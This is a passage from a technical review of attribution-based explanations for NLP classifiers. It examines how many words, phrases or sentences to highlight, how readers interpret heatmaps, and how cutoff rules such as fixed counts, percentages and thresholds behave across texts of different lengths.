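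The results for people and models are therefore compatible, but the human study doesn't confirm the model results. Lu and colleagues provide some indirect support, since their readers also did best with integrated gradients and poorly with LIME. But LIME may have done poorly in both experiments because its scores were poorly estimated. Pruthi and colleagues estimated the scores from only twice as many altered copies of the text as it had tokens.

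### One to three sentences, one to three tokens

Hong and Roth varied the number of items shown to a more capable reader, GPT-5-mini. They explained Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as these models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Their 1,204 question pairs came from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that includes questions the passage does not answer. The reader saw the model's answer to one question and predicted either the model's answer to another question about the same passage or that the model would decline to answer.

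The attribution scores came from MExGen, a method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the model's answer. A fixed template then turned the highest-scoring sentences or tokens into an explanation. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Model explained | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 3 sentences | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens |
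|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 16.9 | 15.4 | 17.7 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Mistral | 9.9 | 14.7 | 16.4 | −1.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen | 14.7 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 13.8 | 14.2 | 16.9 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

On average, three sentences helped more than one, and Hong and Roth conclude that the extra sentences provide useful context. But Mistral accounts for almost three quarters of the increase. For Llama and Qwen, the second sentence lowered the gain and the third raised it again. For Llama, one sentence corrected 265 predictions and made 61 correct ones wrong, so the standard error of its gain is about 1.4 points. Changes of one or two points between cutoffs could easily be noise, though Mistral's increase of 6.6 points probably isn't.

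The tokens made almost no difference. (The published gain for Qwen with three tokens is 0.003 points, which must be a misprint because a single question is worth 0.083.) Hong and Roth think single words lack the context the reader needs. Their printed examples suggest a simpler reason, which is that the top tokens repeated part of an answer the reader already had. The top token was *Arthur* when a model answered "Arthur Woolf" to a question about who patented an engine, and *pseudo* when another answer was "pseudo-sciences".

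Explanations that combined the top sentences with their top tokens gave average gains of 8.6, 7.4 and 8.1 points for one, two and three items. They contained everything in the sentence explanations but helped about half as much. So extra items can make an explanation less useful to a model reader too, although the different wording of the template may have contributed.

### What the sentences told the reader

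For Llama, Hong and Roth found that the top-ranked sentence produced an average gain of 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a sentence picked at random. Random tokens did as poorly as the top tokens. Hong and Roth didn't test two or three random sentences, so the experiment can't show whether the additional sentences helped because of their high scores or because any further sentence would have.

This matters because GPT-5-mini apparently never saw the passage. Hong and Roth write that the reader receives the passage along with the questions, but the prompts in their appendix contain only the first question, the model's answer, the explanation and the second question. If those prompts are complete, a sentence explanation gave the reader part of the text it needed to answer the second question. One of the printed passages has only five sentences, so a three-sentence explanation would reveal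 most of it.

The results fit this interpretation. A random sentence from the passage would sometimes help, and the sentence behind the first answer would help more often, because many of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 closely resemble answerable ones. The test would then resemble the hidden-text experiments of Lu and colleagues more than a display that highlights sentences in a visible passage. The rise from one sentence to three would show how much of the passage a reader needs to answer a question.

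Two other experiments by Hong and Roth support the same conclusion. In the first, the explanation was the step-by-step reasoning that a model wrote before answering. Mistral's reasoning improved predictions of Mistral's answers by 18.4 points, but Llama's reasoning improved them by 16.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage rather than about Mistral. In the second, Hong and Roth trained student models that saw the passage but no explanation when tested. Training on sentence or token attributions changed the exact matches by at most one point.

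The size of the gain also depends on the reader. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. The two readers made exactly the same prediction for only 29% of the questions with sentence explanations. Hong and Roth tried DeepSeek-R1 only with Llama and the top item, so we don't know whether it would also have done better with three sentences.

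### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

A language model can also do well in these tests by ignoring the explanation and classifying the text itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this when they repeated ConSim's experiments with new data and extended them to attributions and written reasons. They showed each of four language models 20 texts and a classifier's predictions for them, with or without explanations, and then had it predict the classifier's output for 20 new texts without explanations. About half of the classifier's predictions were wrong.

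In one condition, the readers got only a task description and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's behavior. They still predicted its output correctly more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Always giving the true label would have scored about 50%, so they matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The equation in the previous section assumed that the reader and the model make errors independently. Here their errors evidently overlapped, either because some texts were hard for both or because the dataset's labels were wrong.

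On IMDB reviews, the shortcut misled the readers. Their answers matched the true label more than 90% of the time when they had only the class names, but they matched the classifier's output just 45% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, with or without explanations.

Scores generally fell when the prompt told the reader models to reproduce the classifier's output even when their own answer would differ. Across all the prompts, with and without examples or explanations, a reader model gave the same answer to the same text between 77% and 90% of the time. Poché and colleagues conclude that the reader models relied mainly on prior knowledge of the task, but stress that this doesn't prove the explanations went unused.

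Explanations made of top-scoring words had very little effect. They significantly improved the predictions of only one reader, Qwen-3.5-9B. Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 showed no significant change, and Llama-3.1-8B did significantly worse. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the reader, none of the 45 pairwise differences between the ten attribution methods was significant, and LIME, which ranked first, led each of the others by at most 0.4 points on average. The same test is therefore unlikely to detect a difference between showing ten words and showing twenty.

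Explanations had the clearest effect on texts labelled with similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. These texts were harder for the readers to classify unaided, so the examples and explanations could help more. All four readers were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and none used step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might use explanations better, but they would also do better on the task without them.

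### Hiding the names of the classes

ConSim tries to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1". A reader may recognise that a biography describes a surgeon, but to answer correctly it must also infer from the examples and explanations which label means "surgeon".

This creates a second shortcut, because an explanation can give away the meaning of the labels. To demonstrate this, the 2026 paper introduces a baseline called classes-as-concepts, which uses each class's name as its explanation. An explanation of a "Class 0" prediction would list "surgeon" as a contributing concept, without showing what information in a biography the classifier uses.

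When the class names were visible, the baseline was only 0.2 points better than no explanation, which was not a significant difference. When the names were hidden, it was 13.8 points better than no explanation and 2.2 points better than the best real explanation method. Hiding the names had therefore led the test to reward explanations for revealing what the labels meant. Hiding class names in the explanations as well wouldn't fully solve the problem, because synonyms and related words can also reveal them.

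Poché and colleagues demonstrated the leak with concepts, but top tokens should cause it too. If a sentiment classifier outputs "Class 1" and the highlighted word is *superb*, the reader can guess that "Class 1" means "positive". One strong word per example may be enough for this, while weaker words further down the list would add little. An experiment with hidden class names could therefore favour a very small k because the top words reveal what the classes mean, rather than because they help the reader understand the model. This advantage wouldn't apply to people who already know what the labels mean.

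The paper recommends several precautions:

- Include a large share of the texts that the classifier got wrong.
- Add a baseline that does nothing except leak the labels.
- Use several readers, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the readers can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

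Neither of the experiments that varied k meets all of these conditions. The students in the IMDB experiment imitated a classifier that was right on 93.5% of reviews, so a student that became better at judging sentiment would also have agreed with it more often. Students trained on attention weights reached 95.2% agreement with the top 10% of tokens, more than a reader who always knew the true label would be expected to score, so they must have learned something about the classifier's errors. For most of the other methods, the scores are too low to rule out that the students had only become better at judging sentiment. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the two readers gave very different results, and the prompts seem to have left out the passage.

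### Cutoffs for readers with limited attention

The main argument for a small k is that people can't take in many words at once. A model reader does not have this limitation in the same form. The linear layperson used by Treviso and Martins adds two hundred weights as easily as ten, and a student model can learn from a whole attribution profile. Language models in these tests also have all their examples in the prompt when they answer, while some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember 16 of them. Even if a model reader does better with forty words than with ten, people may do worse with forty.

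A decline as k grows is also hard to interpret. The students' losses on IMDB and GPT-5-mini's smaller gain from the combined explanation may both come from how the items were presented, so neither is evidence that people would be overloaded.

Making the reader weaker doesn't solve this problem. Treviso and Martins prefer a simple reader so that its success depends on the explanation, while the 2026 paper prefers capable readers because its weakest one gave results that contradicted the others. A simple model also has different weaknesses from a person. It can't infer what a word means in context, which people do without effort, but it never gets tired or overlooks a word.

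Tests with models are better suited to finding out whether the extra tokens contain any information worth showing. If several student models learn no more about a classifier from 20 marked words than from 10, even when they also receive the scores, the second ten probably add little that a person could use. If the students do learn more, the information is there, but only a human study can show whether people would notice it. Models could therefore narrow dozens of possible cutoffs to two or three worth testing with people. In ConSim, Poché and colleagues similarly describe model readers as an approximation that can motivate human studies, not replace them.

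A language model can stand in for people in choosing a cutoff only if its accuracy rises and falls with k as theirs does. Earlier research cited in ConSim found that conclusions from model readers tend to correlate with those from human studies, but agreement on which explanation method is best doesn't imply agreement on how many words to show. Researchers could check this by giving a language model the 4,000 displays per dataset that Lu and colleagues showed to people. A suitable model's accuracy would level off after about 20 words chosen by integrated gradients but keep improving as more randomly chosen words were shown. The model would also have to be misled by words like *well* in the same reviews as the human readers, and a model that knows how film reviews are written might not be.

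## Words, phrases or sentences, and how they are marked

The top two items in an attribution profile can be two words or almost the whole text, depending on the unit. In the invented review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", the top two words by absolute score are *superb* and *thin*, which account for 84% of the total absolute attribution. If the unit is the clause, the top two items are "the acting is superb" and "the plot is thin", which account for 89% of the attribution but contain eight of the nine words. If the unit is the sentence, the top item is the entire review. A cutoff of k = 5 therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the five items are words, phrases or sentences.

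Larger units also need scores, and their ranking depends on how the word scores are combined. Adding them gives "the acting is superb" a score of +0.55, slightly more than *superb* alone, so sums tend to favour long units. Averaging them gives the clause only +0.14, because neutral words dilute the strong one. With both methods, scores of opposite sign can cancel. If a classifier gives *not* a score of −0.40 and *good* a score of +0.35, the phrase "not good" adds up to −0.05 and drops to the bottom of the ranking, although both words mattered.

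### What readers take a colour to mean

How a display marks words can also change what they convey. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people judge a coloured word's importance by its colour alone. In their first study, 50 crowdworkers each saw 150 short sentences from English reviews. A stronger red behind a word meant that it mattered more to a sentiment classifier. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings. The colours were random, so a consistent tendency to rate longer words as more important, for example, had to come from the readers.

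A second study collected 3,750 ratings from 25 German speakers, who saw random colours on sentences that a model was supposedly fact-checking. The third study used real integrated gradients scores for English reviews and collected 9,000 ratings from 60 people. Some of these ratings were for other kinds of display. The table shows which factors significantly affected the ratings of ordinary heatmaps.

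| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many sentences the reader had already seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
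| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |

Colour had by far the largest effect. Schuff and colleagues analysed the ratings with a statistical model that uses its own continuous scale, whose points don't correspond directly to those on the seven-point rating scale. In the first study, the effect of colour spans roughly ten points on the model's scale, while the plots for the other factors each span about one point or less. The German plots for word length and sentence length span up to about 2.5 points. German words in capitals gained 1.9 points over lower-case words, though with a standard error of almost one point, and words with an initial capital gained 0.4. Distortions of this size would rarely make a pale word seem more important than a dark one, but they could reverse the apparent ranking of two words with similar shades.

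In the first study, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area behind a longer word. Readers also compared a word's shade with others in the sentence. One participant gave *Best* a 2 because it was light pink and other words were darker. Strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings than their colour justified, which suggests that readers mixed in their own view of what should matter. Another participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would be important.

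### Marked neighbours

A word's neighbours can also change how important it seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, used the same rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia. They analysed answers from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a fact-checking model. They distinguished neighbours that form a phrase with the rated word, as *ice* does with *hockey*, from unrelated ones. To count as a phrase, two words had to belong together grammatically and occur together unusually often.

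When colours were random, ratings of a word's importance shifted towards the importance shown for its left-hand neighbour if both were in the same phrase. For example, a dark *New* would make a moderately coloured *York* seem more important. Unrelated neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a word looked less important beside a dark one. On the statistical model's scale, the plotted effect spans about 1 point for left-hand neighbours in the same phrase, 0.6 for unrelated words on the left and 0.3 for unrelated words on the right. Two of these three effects were only just significant (p = 0.038 and p = 0.049).

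With SHAP scores, only right-hand neighbours in the same phrase had a significant effect. They shifted the ratings of pale words towards their own importance and those of moderately coloured words away from it. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. In both experiments, neighbours affected the ratings and the effect depended on whether the words shared a phrase, but neither experiment provides a rule that designers could use to correct for it.

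Applying the cutoff word by word can split phrases. If *York* makes the top five and *New* comes sixth, the display marks only half the name, which might make *York* seem less important. Peak detection, which keeps only words that score higher than their neighbours, would split phrases even more often. Jacovi and colleagues question whether text explanations should keep assigning importance word by word.

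### Graded colours or plain marks

Neither group of researchers compared a heatmap with plain highlights on the top words, but their findings suggest what each display would do well. Plain highlights make the cutoff clear and remove the need to compare shades. Some of Schuff and colleagues' participants treated very pale words as if they had no colour. One gave a faintly marked surname the lowest rating and commented that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". A heatmap therefore has a cutoff too, but each reader sets it without realising, whereas highlighting exactly five words sets the same cutoff for everyone.

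However, plain highlights hide differences among the words they mark. In the signed ranking of the invented sentence, *superb* (+0.50) and *but* (+0.10) would look equally important. Longer words would still have larger patches of colour, readers would still bring their own opinions, and marked words would contrast as strongly as possible with unmarked neighbours.

An experiment by Feldhus and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. Its ten participants guessed how a BERT classifier had labelled film reviews. They were right 90.8% of the time with heatmaps and 85.9% with extractive rationales, which only select words. The gap was much wider for reviews that BERT had misclassified, at 74.5% against 58.4%. But the heatmaps showed integrated gradients scores, with words against the prediction in blue, whereas Treviso and Martins' method selected the rationales. The heatmaps' advantage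 may therefore come from better scores or from showing the opposing words, and not from the shading.

Bars are another way to show grades. In their third study, Schuff and colleagues drew a bar for each word, separate from the text, so that long words no longer had more colour. This removed the effect of word length but, contrary to their expectation, not the effect of a word's rank within its sentence. They also tried a corrected heatmap, which made words paler if the statistical model from the first study predicted that people would overrate them. The correction stopped ratings from drifting as participants saw more sentences, but introduced a new distortion by word length. For a display of the top five words, equal-width bars would show the differences between their scores without favouring long words.

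### Scores turned into sentences

Feldhus and colleagues replaced the colours with written descriptions of the scores. They argue that the description must be short because stating how every score relates to every word would overload the reader. The limit matters more here than in a heatmap, where readers can skip a patch of colour, because every additional word takes up part of a sentence. But the study didn't compare descriptions of different lengths, so it doesn't show how many words are too many.

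One version fills in sentence templates automatically. The program moves a window along the text and averages the scores of the words inside each candidate snippet. It keeps snippets whose average exceeds a threshold based on the text's highest-scoring words, joins those that touch, and puts the ones with the highest coverage into the template. Feldhus and colleagues expect the resulting phrases to be easier to interpret than the top k single words, and accept lower coverage for that reason. For the other version, they gave GPT-3.5 the text with a score after each word and asked it to explain the scores.

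The participants, who all had a background in computational linguistics, saw the text and one kind of explanation. They guessed BERT's label and rated the explanation from 1 to 7. The sample contained 80 film reviews and 120 news items.

| Texts and display | Label guessed correctly | Helpfulness | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, heatmap | 90.8% | 4.73 | 4.35 |
| Reviews, extractive rationale | 85.9% | 4.19 | 4.00 |
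| Reviews, template sentences | 87.5% | 4.46 | 4.67 |
| Reviews, GPT-3.5 sentences | 94.1% | 5.80 | 5.88 |
| News, heatmap | 79.8% | 5.26 | 5.02 |
| News, template sentences | 79.5% | 4.65 | 4.90 |
| News, GPT-3.5 sentences | 77.6% | 5.63 | 5.77 |

Template sentences had no clear advantage over heatmaps. Readers found them somewhat easier to understand for reviews but slightly harder for news, and less helpful for both. The GPT-3.5 sentences received the highest ratings throughout, but for news, readers correctly guessed the label slightly less often with them than with heatmaps.

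The good results on reviews may be partly due to what GPT-3.5 added to the scores. It questioned BERT's prediction for 55% of the misclassified reviews and for none of the correctly classified ones. With only two classes, a hint that the model is wrong reveals its prediction, because readers can see what the reviewer thought and choose the opposite. This would help explain why they correctly guessed 84.7% of the wrong predictions with GPT-3.5, ten percentage points more than with heatmaps. GPT-3.5 also misinterpreted negative scores in more than a quarter of its review explanations and once changed "good premise" to "bad premise".

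In a questionnaire that eight participants completed, the template sentences scored 4.0 out of 5 for being concise and quick to read, and the GPT-3.5 sentences scored 2.4. Participants showed little interest in seeing numerical scores in either version.

Readers guessed the label more often for reviews where the template sentences had above-average coverage (92.2%, compared with 87.5% overall). Accuracy with heatmaps was also higher than usual on these reviews (94.4%), even though heatmaps don't depend on what the sentences mention, so the difference isn't evidence that mentioning more words helps. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that a few words dominate the scores in these reviews, which makes the reviews easy to explain in any format.

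### Single tokens, token pairs and span pairs

When a task requires a model to compare two texts, a list of important words doesn't show which words the model connected. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared three units on tasks of this kind: single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans (unbroken sequences of tokens), with each pair taking one item from each text. They used SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and FEVER, where it decides the same about a claim and a piece of evidence.

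To find the spans, the researchers first scored every token pair. An algorithm then grouped strongly linked tokens, and neighbouring tokens in the same group became a span. In an example from Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a pair connects "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County".

The top item of each type contains a different number of tokens, so Sun and colleagues adjusted k for every text:

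θ(x, k) = the number of different tokens in the top k span pairs of text x

They then took as many single tokens or token pairs as they needed to reach θ. If each word is one token, the Los Angeles example contains ten tokens. The fair comparison is with the top ten single tokens, or with however many token pairs contain ten different tokens. This equalises the number of words but not all the information, because a pair also shows which words belong together.

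One test measured simulatability with an agent model, a second network of the same type as the one it had to imitate. The agent received each text with the selected tokens in angle brackets, numbered by rank, and learned to predict the original model's output. Sun and colleagues tested two language models, BERT and BART, and used one span pair to set the number of tokens. The table shows their published gains in F1 score over an agent without explanations, averaged across the two models and two datasets.

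| Attribution method | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 5.4 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Attention | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Span pairs gave the largest average gain with every method, but their lead over single tokens almost disappeared with Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. Sun and colleagues emphasise that span pairs improved the agent's score by up to 7.9 points, but single tokens gained 8.3 in the same setting, BART on SNLI with Shapley values. Sun's thesis, submitted in July 2026, reprints the 2024 paper, so its 7.9-point gain is not a new result.

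Listing the selected tokens after the text instead of marking them inside it reduced the gain from single tokens from 8.3 points to 3.4, but the gain from span pairs only from 7.9 to 6.9. With the tokens listed, span pairs gained just over 4 points on average across all 12 combinations of model, dataset and method, and single tokens just under 3. The agent also received explanations for the texts it was tested on, so the choice of words could have revealed the label. No people took part, so it remains open whether a human reader would benefit from the pairs.

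In the erasure tests, single tokens were the most comprehensive unit in 7 of the 12 combinations and token pairs in the other 5, meaning that removing them changed the model's predictions most. Span pairs were never the most comprehensive, so with the same number of words, they include more that the model could do without. But they were the most sufficient in 7 combinations, compared with 3 for single tokens, meaning that they more often preserved the model's prediction best when everything else was hidden.

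### From paragraphs down to words

In a long document, the choice of unit also affects how much computation the scores require. MExGen, the attribution method behind Hong and Roth's explanations, first scores paragraphs or sentences. It then splits only the highest-scoring ones into smaller parts, down to phrases or words if necessary, and scores those.

Suppose a document has 20 paragraphs, each with five sentences of 20 words. Scoring every word means scoring 2,000 units. Scoring the paragraphs, then the sentences of the top paragraph, and then the words of the top sentence means scoring only 20 + 5 + 20 = 45. Each scored word also has context, because its sentence and paragraph already have scores. A display could show the paragraph first and let readers open it to see the sentence and the words.

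The saving creates a risk of missing important words. Two paragraphs that state the same fact can both get low scores, just as *superb* and *brilliant* did when either was enough for the label, and MExGen may then never examine their words. It may also skip a paragraph that contains strong evidence both for and against the output. The top five words from such a search are therefore the top five only within the parts it examined.

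### When extra words are worth showing

Larger units add words the model hardly used. In the invented review, marking the top two clauses instead of the top two words adds six words but only five percentage points of coverage. The extra words can also hide the cue that matters. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a disappointingly short film about the history of Iran, marking the whole sentence would let readers assume that the model had relied on the criticism, whereas marking only *Iran* would show them that it had relied on that word. People looking for errors in a model therefore need precise marks.

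But marking single words can also mislead. Suppose a classifier labels "The acting is not good" as negative and *good* has the highest absolute score. Someone who sees only *good* will probably guess "positive", and someone who sees only *not* can't guess. Showing "not good" makes the sentiment clear with one extra word, and the other three words add nothing to it. Short phrases won't always be enough. In "I expected to find it funny", a reader needs most of the sentence to tell that *funny* isn't praise.

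How much context an explanation has to include depends on what else the reader can see. If only one word of *not good* is marked in a fully visible review, the reader can glance at the other. A list of words or a text with hidden parts has to include that context itself. The model reader in Hong and Roth's test, which gained much more from sentences than from tokens, apparently wasn't given the passage either. The case for phrases and sentences is therefore stronger when the explanation replaces the text than when it marks words within it.

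The best unit to highlight also depends on the task. Sun's thesis describes a system that uses highlights to guide a model as it writes explanations. Token pairs and span pairs improved the faithfulness of these explanations more on a version of SNLI, where the model relates two sentences, while single tokens worked best on ComVE, where it decides which of two statements makes sense. In another experiment, explanations that stayed close to the selected spans were more faithful, but people found a looser version more helpful. Sun suggests that fragments can leave out context that people consider important, so even a span may be too small for some readers.

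A display could combine both levels by colouring "good" and underlining "not good". Readers would see which word had the high score and how much of the sentence they need to understand it. Underlining would probably work better than a paler shade of the same colour, because some of Schuff and colleagues' participants thought very pale words were unmarked.

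## Fixed counts, percentages and thresholds in short and long texts

Highlighting the top five words marks 25% of a 20-word comment but only 2.5% of a 200-word review. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the number of important words grows with text length, and the simple rules for setting a cutoff are based on different assumptions about this.

The table defines five such rules. "Score" here means a token's absolute attribution score. The scores in each text add up to 1, so the mean score in a text of n tokens is 1/n.

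| Rule | Tokens shown |
|---|---|
| Fixed count | The k tokens with the highest scores |
| Percentage | The highest-scoring p% of the tokens |
| Absolute threshold | Every token with a score of at least t |
| Target coverage | The fewest top tokens whose scores add up to at least c |
| Multiple of the mean | Every token with a score of at least m/n, which is m times the mean |

### A text of 20 tokens and a text of 200

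In an invented example, text A has 20 tokens. Three of them are cues, words that the classifier clearly relied on, and each cue scores 0.20. The other 17 tokens share the remaining 0.40, or about 0.024 each. Text B has 200 tokens. Eight are cues that score 0.05 each, and the other 192 share 0.60, or about 0.003 each. The cues stand out in both texts, so a good rule would show three tokens of A and eight of B.

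| Rule and setting | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens | 3 cues and 2 others | 5 of the 8 cues |
| 10% of the tokens | 2 of the 3 cues | 8 cues and 12 others |
| Scores of at least 0.1 | 3 cues | Nothing |
| Half of the attribution | 3 cues | 8 cues and 32 others |
| Twice the mean score | 3 cues | 8 cues |

With a cutoff of five tokens, readers of text A see two filler words presented as if they mattered, chosen arbitrarily from 17 with the same score. Readers of text B miss three cues as strong as the five they see. The percentage cutoff has the opposite effect, dropping a cue from the short text and adding 12 fillers to the long one.

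The threshold of 0.1 works for text A but leaves the display for text B empty, because scores that add up to 1 get smaller as more tokens share them. At most ten tokens in any text can reach 0.1. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* reports a similar tendency in real attribution profiles, where absolute scores usually fall as sentences get longer.

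Target coverage does badly on text B because weak tokens add up. The eight cues hold only 40% of the attribution, and each filler word adds about 0.3 percentage points, so reaching 50% takes 32 fillers on top of the cues.

Better settings would fix only some of these rules. No fixed count works for both texts, because text A has 3 cues and text B has 8, and no percentage does, because the cues make up 15% of A and 4% of B. No coverage target works either, because it would have to be above 40% to include all three cues in A but at most 40% to keep fillers out of B. An absolute threshold of 0.04 would show exactly the cues in both texts, but it would show nothing in a text of 400 tokens with 16 cues at 0.025. Multiples of the mean allow the widest range of settings, since any multiple from about 0.63 to 4 shows exactly the cues in both texts.

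### Where twice the mean fails

The last rule looks good partly because the example suits it. Suppose the strongest cue in text A scores 0.70, the other two cues score 0.08 each, and the remaining 17 tokens share 0.14. The mean is still 0.05, so the rule shows only the strongest cue, although the other two each score almost ten times as much as the average filler word. A fixed count of five would include all three cues.

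The rule can also show far too many words. Suppose text B's eight cues stay at 0.05 each, but 40 of the other words have attributions of 0.011 each and the remaining 152 share 0.16. Twice the mean is 0.01, so the display now contains 48 words, only eight of which are cues.

Both failures occur because the mean depends only on the number of tokens when the scores add up to 1. Twice the mean is therefore an absolute threshold that adjusts for length but not for how the attribution is distributed. It can also produce long displays, because up to half the tokens in a text can reach it, or 100 words of text B. Dynamic k, the subject of the next section, also uses the text's mean score but combines it with a comparison of neighbouring tokens.

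If all the tokens in a text have similar scores, none of them reaches twice the mean, and the display is empty. That may be more accurate than five arbitrary words. As Sun points out, even the top scores need to be distinctive for a selection to be useful. Sun describes a measure of this by Bhatt and colleagues, the entropy of the scores:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is one item's share of the total absolute attribution. Entropy is zero if a single token has all the attribution and highest if every token has the same score. By this measure, attribution in the original text A is as spread out as it would be over 12 equally important tokens, and in the original text B, over 106. High entropy is a sign that a short list will leave out much of the attribution, but it doesn't determine how long the list should be.

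### The numbers researchers chose

Interviews with practitioners give some support for a small fixed count. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies. Twenty-one described the set of top features as the most critical information they relied on, and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. This shows what they usually do, but not that people understand a model better with 5 to 10 features than with 3 or 20.

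When Krishna and colleagues compared attribution methods on AG News, they used the top 11 words, which they describe as 25% of the average text length. This implies an average of about 44 words. Although the cutoff comes from a percentage, it is a fixed count, so it covers half of a 22-word item and an eighth of an 88-word one.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, showed three professional fraud analysts the six features that contributed most to a model's risk score for a payment. They describe a list of features and contributions as simple and readable, but don't explain why it should have six entries. The analysts made the right decision 62% of the time with only the payment data, 51% when they also saw the model's score, and between 57% and 60% when they also saw the score and the six features. The improvement over the score alone was not statistically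 significant, and the experiment can't show whether six was a good choice because it didn't test other numbers of features.

A cutoff of six also transfers poorly to text. Every payment had the same 111 features, so six was always 5.4% of the input. Texts vary in length, so designers have to decide how many tokens to show when one input is ten times as long as another.

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, used a threshold of 0.1 to find words that definitely mattered to a model, so that they could test whether attribution methods rank irrelevant words above relevant ones. The model was a select-then-predict system that rated beers from written reviews. Camburu and colleagues removed each selected word in turn and counted it as clearly relevant if the predicted rating changed by at least 0.1. The cutoff applies to changes in the model's prediction,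 although *Dynamic Top-k Estimation* describes it as a cutoff on attribution scores.

The threshold is well justified because the true ratings ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that it was also strict. Depending on the aspect of the beer, between 58% and 73% of the otherwise suitable reviews had no word that passed, and the rest usually had only one or two. Camburu and colleagues dropped the reviews with no passing words from their test. A system that has to explain every prediction can't drop any, and with this threshold it would often show users nothing, as happened with text B.

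For the heatmaps in their paper, they switched to a fixed count, colouring the ten highest-ranked words "for visibility reasons" and listing the top five beside each review.

### Copying the length of human rationales

A fixed count can also match the number of words that people mark. The *ERASER* benchmark sets k for each dataset to the average length of its human rationales. Its comprehensiveness measure then shows how much removing that many tokens changes a prediction. This makes sense for comparing attribution methods on one dataset, because every method gets the same number of tokens.

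A 2026 paper, also called *Learning to Explain* but different from the one that introduced L2X, still uses this rule. Its cutoffs are 3 tokens for film review sentences (SST-2), 9 for posts that may contain hate speech (HateXplain) and 15 for sentences judged for grammaticality (CoLA). If a text has fewer tokens than the cutoff, all of them count as important, so the attribution scores don't affect which tokens are selected in a CoLA sentence of 15 tokens or fewer.

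An average also fits individual texts badly. In e-SNLI, a version of SNLI, annotators highlighted the words that explain each label, marking 4 ± 3 tokens per example. A cutoff of 4 is far too high for some examples and too low for others. In a dataset with equal numbers of texts like A and B, the average number of cues would be 5.5, and neither 5 nor 6 tokens would suit either text.

People may also mark more words than the model used. L2X needs a preset number of words to select, so Camburu and colleagues used the average number that annotators had highlighted in a sample of the beer reviews. The table compares these averages with the number of words the select-then-predict model selected.

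| Aspect of the beer | Words people highlighted | Words the model selected |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 23 | 16.9 |
| Aroma | 18 | 11.2 |
| Palate | 13 | 9.1 |

The two columns come from different samples of reviews, so the comparison is rough. But Camburu and colleagues kept only reviews in which the unselected words had no effect on the rating. If L2X must select 18 words and the model used about 11, at least seven of the selected words must be irrelevant, no matter how well L2X works. A cutoff based on human rationales can therefore make an explanation more plausible but less faithful.

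A cutoff can instead come from a test of the model. *Noiser* (2025), which introduces an attribution method for language models, removes the least important tokens one by one until a second model, the judge, can no longer predict the original output. The average share of tokens left at that point is the minimum percentage the judge needs. The judge needed the smallest share with deletion scores, followed by LIME and Noiser, so a percentage that works for one attribution method may be too low for another. Averaging also hides differences between texts. If the judge needed exactly the cues, it would need 15% of text A and 4% of text B. The average of 9.5% would give readers 2 tokens of A and 19 of B.

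### How much overlap to expect by chance

The length of a text also affects what a result at a given k means. Researchers often compare two attribution methods by the share of top-k tokens that they have in common. Suppose that both methods pick k of the n tokens at random. Each token in the first selection then has a k/n chance of being in the second, so the expected overlap is:

expected share in common = k/n

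Two random selections of 5 tokens share on average half their tokens in a 10-token text, but only 5% in a 100-token text. An overlap of 0.5 is therefore at chance level in the short text and ten times chance level in the long one.

This complicates one of Krishna and colleagues' conclusions. They found more disagreement between attribution methods on news items than on tabular data and suggest that disagreement may worsen as the number of features increases. One of their tabular datasets, COMPAS, has seven features, and they compared the top five. Two random selections of five from seven share 71% on average and at least 60%, because only two features are left out of each selection. For random selections of 11 words from 44, the average is 25% and the minimum is zero. Even random rankings would therefore have appeared to disagree more on the news items.

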